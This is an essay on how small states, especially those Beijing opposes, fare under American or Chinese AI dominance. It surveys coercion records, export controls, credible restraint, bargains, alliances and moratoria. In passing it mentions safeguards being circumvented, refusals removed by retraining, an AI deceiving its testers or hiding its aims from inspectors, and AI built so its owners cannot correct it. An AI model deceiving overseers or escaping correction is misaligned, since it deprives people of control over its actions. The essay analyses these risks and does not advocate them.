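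Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that inspectors need to see what is happening in rival states as well as friendly ones, because an engineered disease or an uncontrolled AI would harm countries inside and outside the coalition. The nuclear age produced alliances, but also a non-proliferation treaty and an inspection agency that included enemies. Poor countries, many of them badly exposed to cyberattacks and epidemics, appear in Amodei's proposal mainly as recipients of benefits. Ryan is right that they have little reason to obey rules they had no part in writing. He also admits that inspection is hard, since talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

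### Comfort and moral progress

Most people might live fairly well under Chinese dominance. Oscar Delaney, who works on AI governance and isn't American, expected this in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025), but still preferred an American lead. He thinks a superintelligence could help the Communist Party plan an economy without disasters like the Great Leap Forward, whose famine killed tens of millions. He also hopes a secure Party would tolerate more dissent, though he notes secure dictatorships have rarely relaxed their control.

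In the World Happiness Report, people rate their own lives out of ten. China scored 5.9, slightly below Malaysia, and Taiwan scored 6.7. China's score isn't that of a miserable country, and its gap with Taiwan can't be put down to democracy alone, because Taiwan is also much richer.

OscarD also argues that the persecution of today's minorities would weigh little in a future with trillions of people, most of whom would probably be culturally Han Chinese. Someone who cares about total welfare across the universe might accept this, but it is no use to a state out of favour, whose thirty million people would barely affect that total.

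His main objection to Chinese rule is that it would probably miss out on moral progress. In recent centuries people have come to care more about women, ethnic minorities and animals. He thinks most of these changes began in the West, and that a society with free argument is more likely to discover what is still wrong with its values. One reader asked for evidence that Western moral philosophy is stronger. Another pointed to Mohism, an ancient Chinese school that judged actions by their benefit to everyone long before European utilitarians did. A third objected that he treated the Party's values as fixed, when its leaders had changed their outlook drastically several times in a century. He replied that superintelligence could let leaders lock in their values, which is a fair answer if they get it before their outlook changes again.

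The computer scientist Wei Dai went further in his reply. He said the West also has more people who believe that some behaviour, and even some thoughts, deserve eternal punishment. He doubted that Western government would survive AGI, and feared that subcultures might break away with huge amounts of computing power and their own rules. He was torn and thought both possibilities were incredibly risky, but said he might slightly prefer a Chinese-dominated future, despite his family's history with the Party.

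David Althaus, another reader, had survey results that count against Dai's first point. Between 16 and 19 per cent of his Chinese respondents consistently endorsed making people suffer unbearable pain forever, compared with 10 to 14 per cent of Americans. Dai suspected that the Chinese participants had answered less carefully. Online surveys about hell are weak evidence, but Dai had no survey to support his own claim.

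Some people expect the Party to share the wealth from AI more equally than American billionaires would. A reply to the LessWrong post of April 2025 notes that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and has been reluctant to give consumers money even in a slump. American welfare policy could change after one election. OscarD worries that a state might neglect its people once their work had no value, unless they could vote. Foreigners would lack that protection under either power because they can't vote in Chinese or American elections.

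### What democracy does for foreigners

In 427 BC the Athenian assembly voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a city that had rebelled. It reversed the decision after a second debate the next day, and a fast ship arrived just in time to stop the massacre. Eleven years later Athens attacked Melos, a small island that had refused to join its empire, killed the men and enslaved the women and children. The people of Mytilene were lucky that Athenians argued in public, but they had no right to take part in the debate.

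American institutions work in much the same way for foreigners. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of Donald Trump's tariffs didn't authorise them. No Chinese court could have overruled Xi like that, and he removed his own term limit in 2018. The ruling helped dozens of countries, but it was American businesses and states that had sued, because American importers were paying the tariffs. Trump announced a new tariff under a different law on the day of the ruling. A cyberattack on a foreign ministry would cost American importers nothing, and American judges usually leave decisions about such attacks to the president.

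So the third premise is true about rule at home, and what it describes also gives some protection abroad when Americans share the harm or object to it. The second premise is only partly true. China treated Mongolia very differently from Australia, and the United States treated Guatemala very differently from France, though neither power's political system had changed.

The American advantage also depends on elections and courts surviving. If a small group used AI to seize power in Washington, most of that advantage would vanish, whereas a coup in Beijing would replace one unaccountable ruler with another. OscarD accepts that American democracy may erode, but thinks a country at risk of autocracy is better than one that is already autocratic. That seems right but incomplete. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who replied to him, thinks the comparison should assume that a few people hold power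 and focus on how they would make decisions. Nobody has good evidence about that, since we don't know who they would be.

### Two records of coercion

The United States has used force against foreign governments much more than China has in recent years, but it has also had far more power to do so. The two records are hard to compare because the United States has been well ahead of every other country since 1991, while China has had to act with a stronger country watching.

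| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment over a foreign court case | 50 per cent tariff on many Brazilian goods, and sanctions on a judge (2025) | Two Canadians detained and canola imports restricted (2018–19) |
| Vital goods withheld | Advanced chips from China (since 2022) | Rare earths from Japan (2026) |
| Pressure on individuals abroad | Financial sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court | Detention of Gui Minhai, a Swedish publisher who vanished in Thailand |
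| Territory it wants from others | Greenland | Taiwan, the Senkakus, Arunachal Pradesh and much of the South China Sea |
| Recent force against other states | Capture of Venezuela's president, and attacks on Iran | Border fighting with India, and ramming of Philippine boats |

American financial sanctions have no real Chinese equivalent, because so much of the world's money passes through American banks. The Washington Post found in 2024 that the United States had sanctions on people or organisations in about a third of all countries. After the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Israel's prime minister, the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court. Amazon and Airbnb closed his accounts, and Expedia cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. AI could make it easy to find and punish thousands of people like him at once.

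American chip controls have affected countries besides China. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that let eighteen close allies buy American AI chips fairly freely, barred about two dozen adversaries from buying any, and limited how many everyone else could buy, including Switzerland and Poland. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May, before companies had to comply with it. Amodei thinks denying chips to China may be the most important single way to stop AI-powered tyranny. Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold China down, and both descriptions could be accurate.

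Current Affairs, an American left-wing magazine, attacked Amodei for wanting to arm a government that had "just invaded one sovereign country" and was trying to starve another. It was referring to the January 2026 raid in which American troops seized Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, and to the pressure on Cuba that followed. China hasn't removed a foreign leader by force in decades. But the criticism shows only that American dominance can be bad, which Amodei had partly conceded, not that Chinese dominance would be better.

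### Who may use the best models

In June 2026 America's allies found out that they could lose access to its best AI overnight. The US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that somebody had found a way round Fable's safeguards. To be sure of complying, it switched both models off for all its customers.

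The day before, Amodei had published his plan for a coalition that would share technology, as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) observed. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reported that the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept access to an earlier preview of Mythos while the EU's cybersecurity agency had none.

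The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to look for security risks and report malicious use. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch", according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that the dispute carried over to the NATO summit in Ankara a week later.

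The EU agency received Mythos 5 in September, but not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute didn't get 5.1 either. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, though the institute did test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

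Washington wanted to fix its own networks before others, even friends, could probe them, not to punish anyone. Anthropic also disputed the order in public within hours, which a Chinese company would hardly dare to do. But no court or legislature ended the restriction. The government settled it privately with one company, while allied governments had to wait for the result. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government hadn't published the order.

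As far as is publicly known, China hasn't cut foreigners off from its AI like this, but so far it has had less worth withholding.

### Polls

Gallup asks people in more than 130 countries whether they approve of the leadership of each major power. Between 2024 and 2025, median approval fell from 39 to 31 per cent for the United States and rose from 32 to 36 per cent for China. The American fall followed a change of president, which suggests that many people were judging the president rather than the constitution.

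In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked a question closer to the subject in 25 countries. A median of 37 per cent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 27 per cent trusted China. The two polls are compatible, because Pew's countries are richer on average and include many American allies, and because people can dislike a government while trusting its regulators more than another's. The European Union did best, with 53 per cent, perhaps because few people expect it to dominate the world with AI.

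### Taiwan, Iran, Denmark and Brazil

Chinese dominance would clearly be worse for Taiwan than American dominance. The United States has put tariffs on Taiwan's exports and pressed its chipmakers to build factories in America, and a more dominant United States might demand more, but China wants to end Taiwan's self-government. Taiwan's main worry about American dominance is that Washington might trade it away.

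Iran's rulers would choose China just as easily. American sanctions have shut their banks out of most of the world's financial system. American aircraft bombed their nuclear sites in June 2025, and in February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much bigger attack that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. China buys most of Iran's oil and doesn't press it on its treatment of women. But a state's people can have a very different view from its rulers. An Iranian whose brother died in the protests of January 2026 might prefer American dominance, especially if Chinese cameras helped the police find the brother.

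Until recently, Denmark would have been an easy case for preferring American dominance. It is a founding member of NATO and was in the top group under Biden's chip rule. But in January 2026 Trump threatened Denmark and seven other European countries with tariffs that would last until the United States had a deal to buy Greenland. He dropped the threat within a week and said he wouldn't use force, after refusing for a year to rule it out. Denmark's military intelligence service had warned in December that the United States no longer ruled out force, even against allies. By contrast, when China quarrelled with Denmark in 2009 over a meeting with the Dalai Lama, it wanted a statement opposing Tibetan independence, which Denmark gave.

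I still think most Danes would be better off under American dominance, because they could keep their press and parliament and might outlast a hostile president. Greenland's 57,000 people have more reason to doubt it, and they would also lose the most if a president with a decisive advantage never had to leave office.

Brazil has the least reason to prefer either power. China buys more than a quarter of its exports and has no claim on its territory. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff because Brazil was trying its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, for plotting a coup. He demanded that the trial stop. Brazil's supreme court sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years in prison anyway, and by the end of the year Washington had exempted Brazilian coffee and beef and lifted its sanctions on the judge in charge. Brazil could refuse partly because it had other customers. It might not have them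 if America were dominant, and China would be the only soybean buyer that mattered if China were.

### If nobody controls the AI

All these comparisons assume that someone in Washington or Beijing controls the AI. If nobody does, it hardly matters to Denmark or Brazil who built it, so it may be more important to ask which country is more likely to keep control.

The Party has a selfish reason to be careful with AI. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies the Party's leadership, made this point on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The Party has spent decades making sure that no army, company or church in China becomes strong enough to challenge it, and a superintelligence that ignored its orders would be the most dangerous challenger yet. On this view, a Party more obsessed with power would be more likely to restrain AI. Chinese courts have also ruled in favour of workers whose employers replaced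 them with AI, which suggests that Beijing will slow the technology down when it threatens order. One of OscarD's readers said that Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer, had met a member of the Politburo who took the danger of an AI takeover very seriously.

But wanting control isn't enough if people are punished for reporting problems. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new disease. A Chinese engineer who caught an AI deceiving its testers would have to report it to managers with targets to meet, and couldn't safely go to a newspaper if they ignored him. The Party's inspectors might also look for the wrong thing, since an AI with hidden aims could still recite Xi's speeches. American companies have more outside critics and do sometimes shelve a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

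OscarD expects a Chinese lead to make loss of control more likely. Fewer people in China work on the problem, and a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, so both countries would be rushing. A country a year ahead could spend three months on safety and stay ahead, while a country one month ahead could not. He says he doesn't know whether the United States would use a long lead that way.

The physicist Max Tegmark thinks the danger lies in trying to win. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he attacked an earlier version of Amodei's coalition, which aimed to scale up quickly and gain military superiority. He argued that China would respond by racing too, and that both sides would cut corners. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because he thinks companies are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, and that both countries lose if either finishes. He would have each country allow AI tools that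 meet safety standards and hold back AGI until someone can show that it is controllable. Amodei's June 2026 version partly meets the objection, since it would let governments block unsafe models, but it would still deny China the chips. Tegmark's plan also has a drawback for smaller countries, because he expects Washington and Beijing to strong-arm the rest of the world into following their standards.

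One reader of Tegmark's essay thought the dispute came down to whether loss of control is a bigger danger than permanent dictatorship. Invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose a country rates a world under American-controlled AI at 100 and a world where nobody controls the AI at 0. It rates a world under Chinese-controlled AI at *x*. Without a race, there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody keeps control, and each power is equally likely to be the one. A race raises the American share of those cases to 80 per cent but cuts the chance of anybody keeping control to 70 per cent. The expected values are:

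No race: 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5*x*) = 45 + 0.45*x*

Race: 0.7 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2*x*) = 56 + 0.14*x*

The race is better only if *x* is below about 35. If racing left an 85 per cent chance of keeping control, instead of 70, it would be better whenever *x* was below about 82. A Taiwanese voter who put Chinese rule at 10 would want the race in both cases, and an Iranian minister who put it above 100 would want it in neither. A Dane who put it at 60 would want it only in the second case, and so would need to know how dangerous the race was.

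## What could protect exposed states

Taiwan and Denmark cannot decide whether the United States and China race for AI dominance, so their governments can only try to make the result less dangerous. They might get a promise from the leading power, negotiate an agreement before anyone knows who will lead, rely on a stronger ally for protection, or build up their own strength.

Ukraine has tried most of these protections. In 1994 it agreed to give up the roughly 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia took Crimea in 2014 and attacked the whole country in 2022. Britain and the United States sent weapons but no troops.

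### A promise of restraint

A dominant power could promise to leave other countries alone, but those countries would need a reason to believe it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise credible to rivals such as China, which might start a war if they expected American AI to threaten their survival.

A state can try to show good faith through costly signals, meaning actions that would hurt it if it were lying, but a public promise may not be enough. Suppose an aggressive state would gain 100 by dominating its rivals and lose 30 in reputation by breaking the promise. It can make the promise, wait until it is strong enough, then break it and come out 70 ahead. A peaceful state would make the same promise, so its rivals can't tell from the promise which kind of state they face. The promise protects them only if the aggressive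 state would lose more than 100 by breaking it, because then even that state would keep its word.

Patell and Guest find one exception in their model. An aggressive state might be so afraid of being overtaken that it would rather fight at once than have to keep a promise. Its refusal to make one would then reveal that it is aggressive.

A state can't prove it is peaceful by spending money up front. An aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding a war while it is still vulnerable, so it will pay whatever a peaceful state would. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about deposits that a state gets back only if it behaves.

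AI weakens all such signals because it could change both what a state stands to gain and what its leaders want. A penalty that looks huge today might look trivial to a state that AI had made many times richer, and a good reputation is worth less to a state that no longer needs allies. Patell and Guest call this change in incentives the "power shift" problem. Their "type shift" problem is that a government's character can change, because the president who made the promise might leave office or might come to want domination once it became possible. Regular diplomacy could reassure rivals a little by showing that a government's aims hadn't changed so far.

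A promise can prevent a war, though, without fully convincing the rival. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the United States crushed it, and 40 by fighting a preventive war. It would do better to fight only if it thought the chance of being crushed was above 40 per cent. A promise that lowered its estimate from 50 to 35 per cent would be enough to prevent the war, but the rival would still think it had about a one-in-three chance of being crushed. A country of thirty million that couldn't threaten a preventive war would be even worse off, because the United States would have less reason to reassure it.

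A "foreclosure guarantee" would be much stronger, because it would make an attack difficult or impossible. AI developers write documents, often called model specs, that describe how their models should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these documents, so that a model would refuse if a general asked it to plan a disarming strike.

But users often find ways round such refusals, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train them away. Rivals would also have to be sure that there was no second model in a secret data centre. Even a model that followed the rule might help invent a material or a drone that the army then used without it, or help build a successor that didn't refuse. Developers could try to make every generation of AI pass the rule on to the next, but they would be deliberately building AI whose goals nobody could correct,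 which would be dangerous if they had made a mistake.

Patell and Guest would also give Congress more control over first strikes, though they note that such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have applied to an attack by machines that lasted an afternoon.

They also describe more speculative arrangements, which they admit the United States is very unlikely to accept today. One is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its word. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it didn't control. Americans could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. The chips would have to be worth more to the United States than what it would gain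 from an attack. The United States might be able to take them back by force, but it would at least have to strike the host and its victim at the same time.

Another possible protection is the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks, or only within certain boundaries. For example, a missile might disable itself on entering a neighbour's airspace. The owner might try to fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons. Shields would also have to make up a large part of its arsenal, because otherwise it could attack with its other weapons.

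Patell and Guest also consider a switch that would automatically cut the power to military data centres if their owner launched a first strike. The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a member complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

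### Promises from Beijing

Patell and Guest leave open how their ideas would work for other countries. Those that depend on the US Congress wouldn't work in China. The Chinese constitution gives the National People's Congress power over war and peace, but that body has never voted down a bill in full session, so requiring its consent wouldn't reassure other countries. Public opinion wouldn't help much either, because in a quarrel over Taiwan, Chinese nationalists would probably be angrier at a leader who kept a promise of restraint than at one who broke it.

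China might find it easier than the United States to write rules into AI models. Beijing already tells companies which values their public models must uphold, so it could order all of them to add respect for sovereignty. It could cancel the order just as quickly, and an engineer who told foreigners about the change would be taking a great risk. The rule would not protect Taiwan, because a model that followed Chinese law would treat the island as part of China. A missile that disabled itself at China's border would not protect Taiwan either, unless Beijing agreed that the island lay outside that border.

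Patell and Guest suggest using prized historical artefacts as an escrow deposit, because AI can't make more of them. Taiwan already holds some that China wants. The Nationalists took the best of the imperial collection to Taiwan when they lost the civil war, and the National Palace Museum in Taipei now has nearly 700,000 objects. These haven't softened China's stance towards Taiwan, perhaps because China would get them back by taking the island.

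China broke important promises to Hong Kong but has mostly respected the land borders it has settled. The political scientist Taylor Fravel found that China had compromised in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949. In 2011, for example, it accepted about 1,000 square kilometres to settle its claim to some 28,000 square kilometres of Tajikistan. This is good evidence that China can make and keep a bargain with a much weaker country. But most of those disputes were about remote frontiers. Fravel found no compromise over Taiwan or Hong Kong, and only one over an offshore island.

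A country's promise is easier to believe when outsiders can check it against the country's equipment. China has said since 1964 that it will never use nuclear weapons first. For decades it had only a few hundred warheads and stored most of them apart from their missiles, which made a surprise attack unlikely. Its recent build-up has made the promise harder to trust. A similar promise about AI would have to be backed by something foreigners could count, such as the chips in military data centres.

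### A bargain before anyone knows the winner

Washington and Beijing might also agree to share the benefits of AI while neither is sure of winning. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could make the world so rich that a country could expect to gain more from taking a modest share through cooperation than from trying to win it all. They think such agreements may be possible only before AI progress takes off.

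Suppose that the value of a share to a country is the square root of its size, so that going from nothing to a tenth matters much more than going from nine-tenths to everything. Compare a certain 20 per cent with a 20 per cent chance of getting everything:

Certain share: √0.20 ≈ 0.45

Gamble: 0.20 × √1 = 0.20

If the value of a share is its square root, a certain 20 per cent share is worth more than twice as much as a 20 per cent chance of winning everything. A country with that chance should accept any certain share above 4 per cent, because √0.04 is 0.20. A rival with the other 80 per cent chance should accept anything above 64 per cent. These minimums add up to 68 per cent, which leaves 32 per cent for the two to divide or offer to other countries.

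The square root is a fairly mild assumption, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American government guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume people dislike risk more than that. But a government that mainly wanted to be first might not dislike risk this much. Overconfidence could also prevent a deal. If each side believed it had a 75 per cent chance of winning, each would want a share of at least 56 per cent (0.75²), and no division could satisfy both.

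Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* adds that bargains made before anyone knows who will come out ahead tend to benefit everyone involved, while later ones reflect bargaining power. The United States and the Soviet Union set a small precedent in January 1967, two and a half years before anyone walked on the Moon, when they signed a treaty that forbade any country to claim it. The Americans got there first and claimed nothing, but they gave up little by keeping their word, because there was nothing on the Moon that they could sell.

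The winner of an AI race would have much more to give up. If it had promised its rival 20 per cent, keeping the promise would leave it with a value of √0.80, or about 0.89, while breaking it would leave it with 1. The rival could punish the winner only if the rival were still strong, which the winner's decisive strategic advantage would rule out. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, the United States and China enforce such a deal partly through AI that binds its owner and partly through third parties. But AI that binds its owner has all the difficulties that Patell and Guest describe, and if a third party could force the winner to keep its promise, nobody would really have become dominant.

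Forethought also worries that people might sign away a great deal before they understood what they were giving up. It suggests limiting how much anyone can stake and letting people cancel deals that were clearly misconceived from the start. These safeguards would be sensible in a world with courts, but a dominant state could use them as an excuse not to honour its agreements.

The country of thirty million has a more basic problem. It has no chance of winning the race, so it has no gamble to give up, and the two rivals don't have to offer it any of the spare 32 per cent. In 1494, Spain and Portugal agreed on a line through the Atlantic to divide lands that were still mostly unknown to them. They largely kept to the agreement in the Americas for a long time. Portugal's side turned out to include part of Brazil, where several million people lived who had no say in the agreement. Washington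 might similarly concede Taiwan in a bargain with Beijing.

### Backing a patron

A country that can't compete could ally itself with one of the superpowers and hope that its patron wins. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (Amadori et al.) calls this the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the patron has to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid an extremely destructive war. Even then, the ally could do nothing if the patron decided to ignore its sovereignty.

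Suppose the patron has a 60 per cent chance of winning the race and, if it wins, a 70 per cent chance of keeping control of its AI. Suppose also that it then has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a ruinous war and a 50 per cent chance of respecting its ally afterwards. The chance of everything going well is:

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 17%

These odds are invented, but they show how much can go wrong after a country has picked the winner. They also affect one another. Rendall and colleagues warn that an arms race could end with humanity losing control of AI. If an ally urged the patron to rush, and this raised the patron's chance of winning to 80 per cent but cut its chance of keeping control to 50 per cent, the ally would be slightly less safe, with the total falling to 16 per cent. If the ally instead found a way to raise its chance of being respected from 50 to 80 per cent, the total would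 rise to 27 per cent.

All this applies only if the race produces a dominant power. Amadori and colleagues say the future would be much harder to predict if AI progress levelled off before AI could automate its own development. In that case, an ally would probably keep some influence over its patron, as allies do now.

Poland took a similar risk in 1939 when it relied on Britain's promise to defend its independence. Britain went to war when Germany invaded and ended up on the winning side, but by then Soviet troops occupied Poland. In July 1945 Britain recognised a communist-controlled Polish government.

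A state that negotiates well can get more from a patron. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which used its money and energy to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme of huge data centres. Chatham House considers the UAE a valued partner rather than a vassal, but warns that any such country is betting that one superpower will remain willing and able to provide access for a long time.

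The patron may also want its allies to give up other arrangements that protect them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft letter from the US State Department to 35 governments, which Reuters reported in August. The draft said that signing Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supplies, was incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. It seems to have been aimed at China's new AI organisation, WAICO, but the wording could also cover a club of middle powers. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter.

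For a state that Beijing already opposes, the United States is the only patron available. Because Washington knows this, it has less reason to offer good terms.

### Strength of one's own

A country with its own AI would depend less on others' goodwill. Chatham House thinks most countries cannot achieve complete technological independence but can still gain some control. They can specialise in something that everyone needs, pool their resources with other countries, or buy from several suppliers. Japan combines American chips and cloud services with Japanese-language models for its government. Mixing suppliers requires skilled staff, and others may not fully trust a country that buys from everyone.

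*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments in diplomacy, side with different powers on different issues and mediate between competing sets of rules. But a country can do this only while both superpowers want something from it.

Middle powers could try to build leading models together. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. They think countries without leading models must choose between depending on foreign AI and falling behind because they use too little AI. If Europe and its partners pooled their chips, they could probably train a leading model within a few years, but staying at the frontier would take much more money.

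Abecassis and colleagues are encouraged that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who left those countries for well-paid jobs in California and may not want to return.

Brookings doubts that middle powers can match the superpowers in every area of AI. Five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. In July the EU invited bids for up to seven large AI computing centres and hoped for about €30 billion in combined public and private money. Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea concentrate on AI for uses such as hospitals, ports and power grids, where security matters more than price. The EU's public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year, so they could promise to buy what the group produced. In *Away from the AI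 superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) also prefers small groups of countries with complementary strengths.

The best candidate so far is Noetra, a Japanese venture building AI for robots and factories with investment from 44 companies and organisations. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could still delay it, and it doesn't expect to produce its main robotics model until about 2030. Brookings hopes such projects can copy Airbus, which had backing from European governments and firm orders from airlines. But Airbus took more than 30 years to deliver more aircraft than Boeing, and AI projects may not have that long.

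Even a successful project of this kind wouldn't stop an invasion, but it could keep hospitals open and networks defended if a foreign supplier cut a country off. Such a cutoff is the mildest punishment a dominant power might choose.

Some middle powers have more leverage because of what they sell. American AI companies need Taiwanese chips, South Korean memory and Dutch chipmaking machines. But the Dutch company ASML also depends on the United States, since it makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego. Much of this leverage over China is already gone. In 2019 the Dutch government let an export licence lapse before ASML had shipped one of those advanced machines to a Chinese customer, and Japan has restricted exports of chipmaking equipment since 2023. The two countries can't threaten to stop sales they already block, but they could offer to allow them.

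Nuclear weapons are the strongest protection against conquest if they can survive a first strike, though a small arsenal would probably lose that ability before a large one did. They are less useful in lesser disputes, because hardly anyone would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a few uninhabited islands or a ban on rare earth exports. Getting them is also risky. Taiwan had a secret programme until 1988, when a senior scientist defected and the United States shut it down. If Taiwan tried again, China might attack before it finished.

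Davidson, writing for Forethought, combines several of these ideas in a two-stage plan. He assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence, and that the United States could come to produce 99 per cent of the world's output. In the first stage, allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea use America's need for their help in beating China to demand the same access to AI as American companies get. They also host data centres, buy large stakes in AI companies and keep any nuclear weapons they have. If Washington cut off their AI, they would sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later they might demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

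If that isn't enough, the second stage is to make superintelligence refuse to help anyone crush the middle powers. Davidson's optimistic case is that Americans would give up very little. They could still become as rich as they liked, and would lose only the option of conquering countries they had no wish to conquer.

He acknowledges the pessimistic case. The United States would have to be unable to attack even if it retrained the AI, built a better one or sent the army to destroy it. That means permanently handing military and political power to AI, which he says might seem insane to Americans. It would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector would have to work out "who would win this civil war" between the AI and the people trying to overrule it. He expects a more gradual handover, and wants middle powers to start pushing for it now because they will have less leverage later. In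 *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht doubts that middle powers understand how fast AI is progressing, and fears that they could drift into depending on America's adversaries.

Much of Davidson's plan depends on threatening to side with China. Britain could perhaps make that threat, but it would be much less believable from Japan, and Taiwan couldn't make it at all.

### Stopping the race

Middle powers could also try to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues have proposed an agreement that would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's output and 20 per cent of its people. Members would stop trading AI hardware, software and services with countries outside it. If an outsider's research became more dangerous, they would jointly impose sanctions, then an embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would treat the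 research as an armed attack and claim the right to defend themselves.

The inspections could follow a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. That draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is written for major governments that have recognised the danger. The middle-power version is meant to start without the United States or China and press both to join.

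The EU and Japan together produce more than 20 per cent of world output but have only about 7 per cent of the world's people. To reach the second threshold, for population, they would need India or a long list of other populous countries. But which countries joined might matter more than how many. MIRI argues that a coalition could work without every country if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud computing. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would be a strong start.

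The agreement's main weakness is timing. Amadori and colleagues concede that once a superpower believes superintelligence is close, it may accept severe economic losses for a chance of total victory. It would also already have millions of chips. The members would then have to give up or attack a nuclear power's data centres, and it is hard to imagine the Netherlands launching such an attack. So the agreement would probably have to work early, while the superpowers still doubted that they could win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) offers some hope, using a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

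A state that distrusts Beijing might like this kind of agreement because it doesn't depend on the winner's character, but that state would still face China's existing army. Most countries don't recognise Taiwan and might not let it sign, although the agreement would depend on its chip factories more than on almost anything else. By signing, Taiwan would also be threatening sanctions against the United States, the only country likely to defend it.

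### What suits a state Beijing already opposes

States out of favour with Beijing differ in what they have to lose and what they can bargain with, so the same protection won't suit them all.

| State | What it could best rely on | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Its own missiles, mines and drones, with American support | Washington trades it away, or AI makes its defences useless |
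| Japan | The American alliance, plus AI projects shared with South Korea and Europe | The United States wins and then ignores its allies |
| India | Nuclear weapons, size and good relations with more than one power | Its arsenal becomes too small to survive a first strike |
| Norway and Lithuania | Their European partners, and settling their own quarrels with China | Beijing finds a new reason to be offended |

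Promises from Beijing are least useful to Taiwan and most useful to Norway and Lithuania, because China wants nothing from those two that it could take by force. Japan could benefit from a limited promise about the seas around the Senkakus if it could check whether China was keeping it.

All of these countries would do better to act early, because an alliance, an agreement or a stock of missiles takes years to build.

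The country of thirty million could start by offering to settle the islands dispute as Finland and Sweden settled theirs over the Åland Islands in the Baltic. In 1921 the League of Nations gave the islands to Finland, which had to guarantee the islanders their Swedish language and substantial self-government. Ten countries signed a treaty to keep the islands free of troops and fortifications. Sweden was disappointed but accepted the decision, and the arrangement has lasted for more than a century. Beijing has very rarely compromised over islands, so a similar offer might fail, but it would have a better chance if made before Beijing's machines could take the islands with little loss or expense.
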